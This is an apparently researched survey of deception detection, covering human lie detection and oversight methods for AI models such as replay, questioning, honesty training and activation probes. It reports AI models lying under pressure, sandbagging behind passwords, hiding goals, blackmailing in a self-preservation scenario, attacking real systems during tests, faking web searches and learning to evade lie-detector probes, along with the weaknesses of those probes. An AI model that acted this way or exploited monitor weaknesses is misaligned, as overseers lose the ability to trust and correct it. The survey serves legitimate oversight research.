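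In *Interrogating to detect deception and truth*, Hartwig (2005) tested this approach in a series of experiments with guilty and innocent mock suspects.

| Participants | Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 30 experienced police officers | Questioned a suspect in their own way | 56.7% |
| The same officers | Watched a colleague's interview on video | 56.7% |
| 116 observers of interviews with 58 suspects | Interviewer disclosed the evidence early | 42.9% |
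| | Interviewer disclosed the evidence late | 61.7% |
| 82 police trainees, who interviewed 82 suspects | No training in using the evidence | 56.1% |
| | Training in using the evidence | 85.4% |

The officers gained nothing from being able to ask their own questions. Judgements were more accurate with late disclosure (37 of 60 correct) than with early disclosure (24 of 56), but neither result is clearly different from guessing. Only the trained interviewers did well, judging 35 of 41 suspects correctly, compared with 23 of 41 for the untrained group. With so few interviews, the true accuracy of trained interviewers could be anywhere from about 72% to 93%.

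The training taught the interviewers both to question suspects in a way that produced contradictions and to use these in their verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show which contributed more. Hartwig also asked the suspects about their strategies. Guilty suspects had plans such as preparing an alibi or keeping their story consistent, while innocent ones mostly intended to say what had happened. The method relies on this difference, and it would work less well on a liar who guessed what evidence the interviewer had.

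Later research supports the mechanism more firmly than the size of the effect. Oleszkiewicz (2021), in *A meta‐analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects*, found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more than innocent ones did. Guilty suspects also contradicted it more when interviewers disclosed it late or gradually than early. But there were signs that small studies had inflated some of the effects. The review also counted contradictions, which an interviewer still has to notice and interpret correctly.

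### Disputes over the size of the gains

Other interviewers try to make lying harder. In the cognitive approach, they give suspects extra mental work, encourage them to say more or ask unexpected questions. *A cognitive approach to lie detection*, a 2017 meta-analysis by Vrij, Fisher and Blank, reported an overall accuracy of 71%, against 56% for standard interviews. *A critical look at meta‐analytic evidence for the cognitive approach* reanalysed the data and found a much smaller advantage. It criticised the original analysis for relying on abnormal control groups and for mixing people's judgements with classifications made by statistical formulas. A formula may separate liars from honest people in a set of interviews even if no human listener could.

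*Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy of human observers?* (Mac Giolla and Luke, 2020) covers only people's judgements. Average accuracy was 60%, falling to 55% after a correction for bias, with a confidence interval of 49% to 61%, which includes chance. Observers who knew which cues to focus on were right 75.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for those who did not. The studies varied widely, showed signs of publication bias and provided little evidence about how liars might adapt.

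Some researchers look for details that an investigator could check, such as the name of a witness, since liars have reason to avoid them. A meta-analysis, *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements* (2021), supported the approach's main prediction but called for larger samples and independent replications. The effect was larger when the statement was an alibi and smaller when people had an incentive to appear credible. The smaller effect is a concern because most liars outside the laboratory have such an incentive. Researchers also have to decide what counts as a given type of detail, and *Reproducibility in lie detection research* (2025) warns that this flexibility can produce false positives.

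### How lies come out in ordinary life

Park, Levine and colleagues asked 202 students to recall a lie they had discovered and explain how they found out (*How People Really Detect Lies*, 2002). The students mostly cited information from other people, physical evidence, confessions and inconsistencies with what they already knew. Only about 2% had relied solely on the liar's behaviour at the time. Discovery often took days, weeks or months. Buckley and Fränz asked military officers similar questions about lies at work, and the officers reported combining information from other sources with their own observations of the person.

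A recall survey has no control group and can't measure accuracy, because people can only report the lies they discovered. It misses lies that left no evidence and had no witnesses. People may also remember the proof better than whatever first made them suspicious. Someone who checked a receipt because of an odd tone of voice might report only the receipt, even though they wouldn't have looked at it otherwise. The survey is good evidence about what confirms a lie, but weaker on what prompts people to look for one.

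Sánchez and Masip (2020), in *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?*, point out that laboratory participants are suspicious because researchers explicitly ask them to judge honesty. They also describe earlier research in which people continued to believe that behaviour gives liars away, even though they had mostly discovered lies through evidence. An overseer who shares this belief may spend too much effort on how an AI system's answers sound and too little on its records. But the records that expose a lie may turn up only after the lie has done its damage.

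### The polygraph and brain imaging

A polygraph records breathing, sweating, heart rate and blood pressure. These reflect arousal, which can have many causes besides lying. In the most common type of test, the examiner asks about the crime ("Did you take the money?") and also about vague misdeeds that would make most people uneasy ("Have you ever taken something that wasn't yours?"). The examiner treats a stronger reaction to the questions about the crime as a sign of deception. But an innocent suspect may also react more strongly to those questions, because they could go to prison for the crime.

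Another test, the concealed information test, is used to check whether a suspect recognises details of the crime. The examiner lists several possible details, only one of them correct, and checks whether the suspect reacts most strongly to that one. With five questions and five equally plausible options each, an innocent person would have a 1 in 3,125 (1/5⁵) chance of reacting most strongly to the correct option every time. The suspect doesn't have to say anything false for the test to work. However, the examiner needs details that only the culprit would recognise, so the test no longer works once news reports have published them.

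The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed 57 polygraph studies. The median AUROC was 0.86 in laboratory studies and 0.89 in a much smaller group of field studies. If the scores of liars and honest people follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.86 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 78%, far better than unaided judgement of strangers. The panel concluded that tests about specific incidents perform well above chance but well below perfection. It also thought the studies probably overestimated accuracy in real use.

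The field figure is especially doubtful because investigators seldom have independent proof of who lied. Researchers often rely on confessions, which can make a useless test look perfect. Suppose a test fails half of all suspects at random. Of 100 guilty suspects, 50 fail, the police question them further, and 20 confess. The 50 who pass go home, so nobody learns that the test was wrong about them. Innocent suspects who fail rarely confess, which hides those errors too. A researcher who includes only suspects who confessed will find that the test was right in all 20 cases. Court verdicts only partly solve this problem, because juries make mistakes and may have heard the same confession. Studies of how well detectives judge real suspects face the same difficulty. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019) updated the Council's report and judged that the quality of polygraph research had changed little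 and that the report's conclusions still stood.

Even an accurate polygraph would be a poor way to look for rare offenders. The Council imagined using a polygraph with an AUROC of 0.90 to test 10,000 employees, 10 of whom were spies. If the examiners set the threshold to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 innocent employees would also fail. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms to about 40 but catch only two spies. This problem comes from the low base rate, so changing the threshold can't remove it. It would affect probes, the AI counterpart of bodily measurement, in the same way.

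Brain imaging measures something closer to thought, but it does not measure lying either. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, a rough guide to which parts of the brain are working harder. Regions involved in attention and self-control are often more active when people lie, perhaps because lying takes effort, but they are also active in many other demanding tasks. Brain fingerprinting uses electrical signals the brain produces when a person recognises something, so it shares the limits of the concealed information test. BBC Science Focus' *How to actually catch a liar* describes both polygraphs and brain fingerprinting as controversial.

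Kozel, Johnson and colleagues (2009) used fMRI on people who had committed a mock act of sabotage and on others who had not. The scans correctly identified all nine saboteurs tested but cleared only five of 15 innocent participants, a balanced accuracy of about 67%. The first figure alone would make the method seem flawless. Polygraph and brain-imaging results also depend on how far the person cooperates.

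### Information and intelligence

The studies of background knowledge support Claim 4, that better evidence improves detection more than closer scrutiny of behaviour does. In those studies, the judges who did better had seen the same behaviour as those who did worse. The polygraph fits the claim less well. It examines the suspect more closely and provides no new facts about the crime, yet in laboratory studies it beats unaided judgement by a wide margin. Claim 4 is therefore more plausible if it is limited to scrutiny without instruments. An instrument that detects signals people can't see may help considerably, provided that someone has established what the signals mean.

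These studies give mixed evidence for Claim 2, that more intelligent evaluators detect little more from the same information. Once skilled agents had drawn out the relevant facts, students watching the recordings did nearly as well as the agents. When suspects confess or contradict known evidence, an observer's intelligence can add little. But in the studies that Mac Giolla and Luke reviewed, telling observers which cues to use made a difference of 23 percentage points. A sufficiently intelligent observer might have worked out the cues alone, but nobody appears to have tested this.

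It is also unclear whether intelligent interviewers obtain better information. Hartwig's experienced officers could ask whatever they liked and still did no better than when they watched a video, so experience alone was evidently not enough. The federal agents were chosen for their expertise, but their success could have come from practice, authority, a good list of questions or something else. A proper test would measure interviewers' intelligence, give them the same case file and the same amount of time, and compare what they found out. Based on the findings so far, improving interviewers' method is the more dependable approach, since police trainees who learned how to use the evidence judged far better than officers with years of experience.

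## Experiments that rerun or question the same AI

An interviewer who has told a suspect about the evidence can't undo the disclosure. But an AI model keeps no memory of earlier runs, so an overseer can return it to any point in a conversation as often as they like. This allows four operations that are rare or impossible with people.

- Resampling means drawing many answers from the same model in the same situation. A model picks its words partly at random, so the answers vary, and resampling shows how often each one occurs.
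- Replay means running the model through a recorded situation again, usually with one detail changed. It can show which details the model's behaviour depends on.
- In memory-free questioning, the overseer adds a question to a copy of the conversation, records the answer and discards the copy. This can expose contradictions, because the model can't adjust one answer to fit another.
- An honesty-trained copy is a version of the model that the overseer has trained further to be truthful and then asks about the original's statements. It may report things that the original knows but conceals.

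### Resampling and majority votes

A single run doesn't show whether an action was typical. In 2026, Anthropic examined four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. One of these models eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped its attack. When the researchers reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, so its restraint seems to have been largely luck.

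An overseer with a weak evaluator could collect 101 judgements of each case and go with the majority. If each judgement had a 54% chance of being correct in every case, and the judgements were independent, the majority would be right about 79% of the time. This figure is the chance that at least 51 of the 101 judgements are right. It is the sum of C(101, *k*) × 0.54^*k* × 0.46^(101−*k*) for *k* from 51 to 101, where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judgements out of 101.

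If half the cases are fairly easy, with a 62% chance of a correct judgement, and the other half are misleading, with a 46% chance, the average is still 54%. But the majority is right in about 99% of the easy cases and only 21% of the misleading ones, or 60% overall. Collecting more judgements lowers the overall figure.

| Judgements per case | Majority correct if every case stands at 54% | Majority correct if half stand at 62% and half at 46% |
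|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% |
| 101 | 79% | 60% |
| 1,001 | 99% | 50% |

Repetition removes random error but not error that the judgements share. Even a little shared error can spoil the vote. In this example, the correlation between two judgements of the same case is only about 0.03. The split also resembles the human averages, with people correctly judging 61% of truths and 47% of lies. If those rates applied to every truth and every lie, a very large panel voting by majority would believe almost everything and be right half the time.

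Running one AI evaluator 101 times is unlikely to produce independent judgements, because the same training shapes every run. Resampling the subject model has a similar limit. Anthropic's researchers note that sampling more answers at the same points in a transcript would have added little precision, because those answers are highly correlated. A model that has learned to give a particular false answer may repeat it in every sample, so agreement between samples shows only that the answer is stable.

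### Replay with one detail changed

Replaying a scenario with a detail changed adds evidence that a larger vote can't. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro was explicitly instructed to use only one tool. When the tool malfunctioned, the model broke the instructions, which looked like possible deception. It stopped doing so once the instructions explained what to do if the tool failed. *Model Incrimination* notes that a worrying action is not enough to establish bad intent, since confusion can produce the same action. It therefore starts an investigation by listing hypotheses about the cause.

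Suppose an evaluator thinks a model's behaviour is equally likely to come from confusion or deception, and that clearer instructions would stop a confused model 90% of the time and a deceptive one 30% of the time, since a deceptive model may take the clarification as a sign that it is being watched. If the behaviour stops after the instructions are clarified, the odds become 3 to 1 in favour of confusion. The evaluator could not get this evidence by rereading the original transcript.

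Researchers at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, use this approach systematically, varying features of a model's environment and measuring how often the model takes unsanctioned actions, such as deleting messages that suggest restricting it. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that finds unexpected behaviour in real use and tests explanations for it by editing the prompt. AI agents with tools for reading a model's activations predicted the results of these edits no better than agents that only read the transcript, which is a good reason to run the edits rather than predict their results.

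A changed answer may be random variation. If a model misbehaves in five of ten runs before an edit and three of ten after it, the edit may have done nothing. Even if the true rate were 40% in both sets, the number of runs with misbehavior would differ by two or more about half the time. With 100 runs in each set, a fall from 50 to 30 would be hard to explain by chance.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied models' chains of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, by rerunning the model 100 times from each sentence. In their test scenario, a model can blackmail an employee over an affair, apparently to protect itself. They collected 20 chains of thought from each of four models, all of which led to blackmail. Models often rewrote a deleted idea a few sentences later, so the researchers also looked at reruns in which the idea never came back.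 Removing statements about self-preservation had almost no effect on the outcome, while removing statements that formed a plan had a larger one.

An evaluator who only read the reasoning might well have concluded that self-preservation was the motive. The experiment is evidence that the stated reason didn't cause the model's choice, but it doesn't rule out the motive. Deleting a sentence leaves the rest of the scenario unchanged, and a motive could affect the choice without appearing in the reasoning.

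Macar and colleagues also studied an influence that the model never mentioned. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, and selected reasoning that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They then added this reasoning, one sentence at a time, to a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The more sentences they added, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had apparently biased many small steps, so a reader looking for one bad step could easily miss its effect.

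The effect of an edit also depends on whether a person or the model wrote it. Sentences that the researchers wrote to discourage blackmail had little effect on the outcome. Sentences with a similar purpose that the model had produced during resampling had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. When an overseer's handwritten edit changes nothing, the reason may therefore only be that the model would never have produced that sentence.

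Replay can also reveal a gap between what a model says and what it does, which questioning alone could miss. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as a simulation while preparing to publish malicious software. The researchers replayed the moment before it committed to this plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of replays, roughly the same share as before. It stopped using its original route only when the added evidence stated unambiguously that the system was on the public internet.

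### Comparing a statement with a belief

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separated lies from mistakes by asking a model about the same fact with and without a reason to lie. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a fact that people can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The procedure is as follows:

1. Give the model a prompt in which honesty conflicts with another goal, for instance by casting it as a campaign worker who has to win over a voter. Record what it states.
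2. Ask the model about the same fact three times without the pressure. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, ask two further indirect questions. If the answers are inconsistent or the model doesn't know, record that it has no belief.
3. Have another AI model convert each response into a definite answer, or note that it contained none.
4. Compare the answers. A statement that contradicts the model's belief is a lie. A belief that contradicts the facts is an error.

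Under these rules, a true statement counts as a lie if the model believes the opposite. Evasive answers and misleading omissions don't count as lies. The neutral question would give the test away to a human sender, because they would remember their answer and could repeat it under pressure or prepare an excuse for changing it.

Among ten prominent models of early 2025, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). The scoring may explain part of the lower honesty, because larger models gave consistent answers more often and so more of their statements could count as lies.

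The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic verdict 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, in a way meant to remove the pressure, and its answers matched the verdict in 83.6% of cases. Both checks support the automatic verdicts, but they rely on the assumption that an answer given without pressure reveals a belief.

The comparison also assumes that pressure changes only what the model says. If the prompt changes what the model believes, a sincere answer will look like a lie. For this reason, Ren and colleagues left out prompts that claim to present new evidence. Later experiments suggest that prompts can still change beliefs, and that models find some of the scenarios implausible.

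### Questions that leave no memory

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi et al., 2023) describes a lie detector that works without knowing the facts or seeing the model's activations. After a suspect statement, the researchers asked the model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions, resetting the conversation to the point just after the statement before each one. Some questions mentioned lying, some were about unrelated facts, and some were ambiguous or nonsensical, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no. A simple statistical formula then estimated from the answers whether the statement was a lie.

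The researchers fitted the formula only to statements by GPT-3.5, with and without instructions to lie. The formula's AUROC was above 0.99 on new topics and between 0.94 and 1.0 on four versions of the older GPT-3 that had been trained to lie. It was 0.76 in role-plays where the model had an incentive to lie but no instruction to. The formula failed on answers that agreed with the user's mistaken opinion, with an AUROC of 0.42, though using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the answers themselves raised this to 0.74. Asking GPT-3.5 directly whether it had just lied detected none of its lies.

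The detector seems to have picked up a general readiness to lie, because its scores closely tracked how likely the model was to lie in its next answers. It could flag a model that had been told to lie but had not yet done so, and miss a lie if the model was then told to be truthful. It might therefore miss a model that strategically tells one lie and answers everything else honestly. The models are now several generations old, so the high scores are mainly of historical interest.

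Anthropic's researchers used memory-free questioning on the incident transcripts by cutting them off at many points and asking the model about its situation. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the researchers promised that its operators would not read the reply. An overseer can ask copies of the same model both versions of the question, while a person who had heard the promise would be harder to question again. But the difference does not show which answer was sincere.

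The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result that the original had received from its tools, without the preceding conversation. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. Only 1% of the original's actions were followed by a clear recognition that the evidence was real. This suggests that the original could recognise the evidence but the context biased its reading. Part of the gap may have other causes. The researchers asked the copies directly whether each result was real, while the original had to raise the question itself. The original had also read at the start that it had no internet access, which gave it some reason to expect a simulation.

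### Copies retrained for honesty

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, tested whether further training could work as a truth serum. Their five settings covered both prompted lies, which a model's instructions or situation call for, and trained lies, which further training has built in.

| Setting | Type of lie | What the model does |
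|---|---|---|
| MASK | Prompted | States falsehoods when its role creates pressure to |
| Harm pressure | Prompted | Answers multiple-choice questions wrongly if the user seems to intend harm |
| Password lock | Trained | Solves maths problems badly unless the prompt contains a password |
| Secret side constraint | Trained | Follows an encrypted instruction but denies knowing of it |
| Auditing game | Trained | Pursues a hidden goal but denies having it |

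The researchers trained the models on unrelated conversations in which an assistant with harmful instructions admits to them, or confesses to an earlier lie. They used no examples of honest or dishonest answers from these settings, because an overseer would have none in the cases that matter most. The training raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that encourages honesty raised it to 65%. Further training on other material, such as code, had a clearly smaller effect, so the improvement did not come merely from the models forgetting how to lie.

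The gains varied between settings. The best method reached about 80% honesty or more on MASK, harm pressure and the secret side constraint, but worked least well in the auditing game, where honesty training reached 36% and prompting 10%. The truth in that game concerns the model's own goal, and the researchers were unsure how well the model knew it. They also tried to confine honesty to a special mode of answering, but the models still sometimes lied in that mode.

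To detect lies, the researchers asked a model whether a transcript contained falsehoods. The original models judged their own statements fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.82. Honesty-trained copies given an honesty prompt reached 0.88.

A less reassuring explanation for the original models' high score is that the researchers had trained three of them to lie, but not to defend their lies when acting as a judge in a separate conversation. The result suggests that training a model to lie does not automatically make it lie consistently. A strategic deceiver would have a reason to lie consistently, but none of the five settings tests one.

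Confessions can also be false. In the password setting, the researchers had the model continue the conversation after its solution. It said it had made a mistake after 77% of wrong solutions, but also after 40% of correct ones, a balanced accuracy of about 69%. A retrained copy raises a similar worry because it is not quite the same model. Training could teach it to confess even when it has nothing to confess, or change the goals the overseer wants to ask about.

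An overseer who can check confessions may not need a retrained copy. In the auditing game, when the original AI was given an honesty prompt and answered four times, at least one answer was honest about as often as a single answer obtained with the best honesty method. One confession is enough if the overseer can confirm it, even though a majority vote would discard it.

### Replaying real conversations

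All these methods can mislead if the model recognises a test. It may behave better than usual, or it may notice which bad action the test is meant to detect and take it on purpose, as *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports of some Gemini models.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to avoid this by using real conversations instead of invented tests. The OpenAI researchers took conversations between ChatGPT users and an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

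When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate at which it labelled replayed conversations as tests was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. Replays therefore come much closer than traditional tests to the indistinguishable tests that would catch the treacherous coding assistant. But in this comparison, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model that continues an older model's conversation may find more clues, such as earlier replies in a style it would not use.

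The researchers also used the replays to forecast how common each type of misbehaviour would be. For types whose frequency changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction of change right 84% of the time. On the types that a traditional set of difficult prompts also covered, they were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that each type would stay as common as before. Their largest error was for a misleading habit in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. The researchers attribute the error mainly to differences between the replay software and the real product.

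Models that act through tools are harder to replay, because the files and websites they used may have changed, and running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm the overseer wants to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another AI model imitate the tools' responses. With access to the original code, past responses and other records, the imitating model produced runs that an AI judge mistook for the real ones in 49.5% of comparisons, where 50% would mean the judge could not tell them apart. Without this access, the figure was 11.6%.

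A large replay can still miss rare behaviour. If a model deceives a user disastrously once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing at least one case.

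## Experiments that read an AI's activations and reasoning

Rerunning a model reveals little if it tells the same lie every time and always denies lying. An overseer can also examine the model's activations or chain of thought to see how it arrives at an answer. Activations exist for every word a model processes, but they are long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly. The chain of thought is readable because it is ordinary text, though it may omit important parts of the reasoning.

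### How a probe works

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands, for each token. A probe converts such a list into a score for dishonesty. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a typical one as follows:

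1. Collect answers with labels. Their dataset has about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply to the same question, and they used 5% of it for the probe. In one example, a finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive reply denies that the company's app recommended unsuitable content to underage users.
2. Run the model over each answer and record its activations at one point. They used the middle layer at the last token.
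3. Fit a logistic regression, a standard formula for yes-or-no outcomes: score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)). Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* gives each activation a weight, and *b* is a constant. The fitting procedure looks for the weights and the constant that best separate deceptive answers from truthful ones.
4. Choose a threshold above which an answer counts as a lie. Lowering it catches more lies but flags more honest answers.

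The probe takes little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. But only the labels connect its score to honesty. The formula uses whatever distinguishes the answers labeled deceptive from those labeled honest, so if the deceptive ones also happened to be longer, the probe might measure length instead.

The usual reference for this method is *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They gave a model the same factual statements after instructing it to be honest and after instructing it to be dishonest, so any difference in the activations had to come from the instruction. They then applied the probe to more realistic scenarios, such as a model concealing insider trading. According to Cundy and Gleave's summary, its AUROC reached 0.99, and it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of honest ones.

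The UK AISI paper *Did You Lie?* could reproduce this performance only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe scores an answer by averaging over its tokens, but the code had set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens. Correcting this reduced the share of lies caught in a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC, which involves no threshold. But an overseer has to use some threshold, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that small changes, such as reading a different layer, could greatly alter how many lies the probe caught.

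AISI also trained probes of this kind on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters and tested how well they detected lies. The median balanced accuracy was 0.84, and the probes tended to do better on more capable models. This is some evidence that more capable models aren't necessarily harder to catch lying when the evaluator can read their activations. However, the prompts told the models to lie, and nobody had trained them to evade the probes.

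### Why probes fail on new kinds of lie

Liars' Bench, a 2025 dataset by Kretschmar and colleagues, collects lies and honest answers from several openly available models, which were prompted to tell some of the lies and trained to tell others. According to AISI's summary, both Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe and the detector that asks unrelated questions performed close to chance in many of the dataset's settings. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, add that existing detectors did especially badly when the transcript alone didn't reveal the lie, which is when an overseer would most need a probe.

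Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of these failures. Part of it uses multiple-choice questions to create harm pressure, as Wang and colleagues did. AISI estimated that about a third of the questions in the underlying set had a wrong or ambiguous answer key. For one model, an AI checker disagreed with the key for 34% of the answers labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. AISI was unsure how much this affected the results. EleutherAI also objects to the benchmark's definition of a lie. In one example, a model says that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer, and then places Ankara in Luxembourg. The benchmark counts this as a lie, although it would deceive nobody.

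Even so, EleutherAI's own probes were unreliable on unfamiliar data, which supports the general finding. One of the contest organisers' baseline probes had an AUROC of 0.989 on answers from one model and 0.479 on answers from another in the same dataset. EleutherAI's final entry used only one linear probe, and only when the transcript included tool use and an AI judge had found no factual claims to check.

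von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the cause of such failures. They asked models factual questions, with each model answering once as an ordinary assistant and once as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. It is debatable whether a model playing a flat-earther is lying, so they defined a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant.

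Most of the eight earlier probes the researchers tested separated the true answers from the false ones fairly well. But the true answers always came after the assistant's instructions and the false ones after the character's, so a probe could succeed by reacting only to the instructions. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the character's instructions. In another test, a model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, and the probe had to compare "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but obeys it. The table gives the AUROC of some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

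| Probe | Different instructions | Same instructions | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, role-play | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| *Did You Lie?*, follow-up question | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Cundy and Gleave | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

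In the obedience test, the four earlier probes tended to score correct answers as more dishonest than wrong ones. This is probably because developers train chat models to be honest, so a model that lies is usually also breaking a rule, and the probes learned to detect rule-breaking. That could also explain why a probe's scores sometimes reverse on new data, since the feature it measures may accompany lying in one setting and honesty in another.

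von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe partly on examples in which the model had orders to answer wrongly, so that truth and obedience conflicted. Its perfect score in the obedience test is therefore unsurprising, but its success with the characters is more informative. Other misleading features probably remain. On one newer model, AISI's probe passed the obedience test and two similar ones almost perfectly, yet its AUROC was 0.17 when both answers followed the character's instructions.

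### Training a model with a lie detector

Developers often train models on raters' choices between pairs of answers. If the raters can't spot a convincing lie, the training may reward it. Cundy and Gleave tested a possible remedy. A probe checks every answer, a cheap rater judges the unflagged ones, and an expensive but more reliable rater judges the flagged ones. But the model still earns a reward for any lie the probe misses, so training could teach it to evade the probe instead of being honest.

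Both outcomes occurred. In some runs, more than 85% of the trained model's answers were deceptive and evaded the probe. Three conditions favoured honesty:

- The probe caught a high share of lies.
- A strong penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour.
- The model had little room to explore during training. When it learned from fixed pairs of answers instead of its own attempts, fewer than 25% of its answers were deceptive at realistic detection rates.

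These experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, extended them to Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. In its simulated ratings, a lie beat a truthful answer about 73% of the time if it was unflagged and about 12% of the time if it was flagged. With the probe set to flag 99% of deceptive answers, undetected deception fell from 34% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% for the 405-billion-parameter one.

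The probe's 99% detection rate is compatible with the 14% that could go undetected because the two figures measure different things. The 99% is the share of lies the probe catches in the data the researchers used for training. The 14% is a share of all the trained model's answers, and the researchers calculated it with a separate, fixed threshold, so it is mainly useful for comparing models of different sizes.

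Better probes explain only part of the fall from 34% to 14%. Probes tended to improve with model size, but the AUROC was above 0.98 even for the smallest models. Larger reward models, which score answers during training, also learned the cheap rater's preference for undetected lies more accurately. The researchers think this was offset by the larger models being less deceptive before the last stage of training. They ran the largest model only once, but the trend held without it as long as the probe caught at least 80% of lies. The trend was weaker for the Qwen models.

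A cheaper version of the method, which penalised flagged answers instead of sending them to the expensive rater, worked about as well. But all versions depended on suitable training data for the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that, with the threshold set to catch 90% of lies, a probe trained on the same kind of data as the task flagged 0.3% of Llama's honest answers. A probe trained on the MASK benchmark flagged 3.7%, and one trained on simple true and false facts flagged 14%. For Qwen, training the probe on MASK instead of task-like data raised the rate from 1.9% to between 43% and 67%.

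The probe was also unnecessary in this setting, because every lie contradicted something earlier in the conversation. The researchers acknowledge that a monitor that read only the text would outperform it. The study is therefore better evidence about the effects of training with a detector than about whether monitors need to read activations.

### When lies are rare

As with polygraph tests for spies, even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a lie and the probe catches 90% of lies. A million answers would contain 1,000 lies, and the probe would flag 900 of them. The table shows the result at the three false positive rates for Llama.

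| Data used to train the probe | False positive rate | Lies flagged | Honest answers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the task | 0.3% | 900 | 2,997 | 23% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 900 | 36,963 | 2.4% |
| Simple true and false facts | 14% | 900 | 139,860 | 0.6% |

For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.09%. A flag from any of these probes is therefore weak grounds for concluding that a particular answer is a lie. But the best probe would still help reviewers decide what to check. By reading only the 3,897 answers it flagged, about 0.4% of the total, they would see 90% of the lies. With the worst probe, they would have to read about 141,000 answers to find the same 900 lies.

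Like a polygraph, a probe misses many more cases when its threshold is stricter. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects false statements by AI agents. The probe caught 56.8% of the cases at a false positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. AUROC can be high despite this weakness because it averages over all possible thresholds, including many that produce too many false positives to be practical.

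### Chain of thought as a second source

A model's reasoning can show whether a wrong answer is a lie or a mistake. If the reasoning contains the right answer and a decision to state a different one, the wrong answer is a lie. In AISI's tests on prompted lies, GPT-5.5 Pro read each model's reasoning and answer and judged whether the model had lied, without being shown the instructions to lie. Its balanced accuracy was about 0.98 on several of the most capable models, higher than that of any other detector tested.

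GPT-5.5 Pro scored only 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, which don't write separate reasoning, while the Goldowsky-Dill probe scored 0.74 to 0.84. Most of GPT-5.5 Pro's success therefore seems to have come from reading the reasoning. These four models are also less capable than most of the others, which might explain part of why GPT-5.5 Pro did worse on them. AISI had not asked any of the models to hide their lies in their reasoning.

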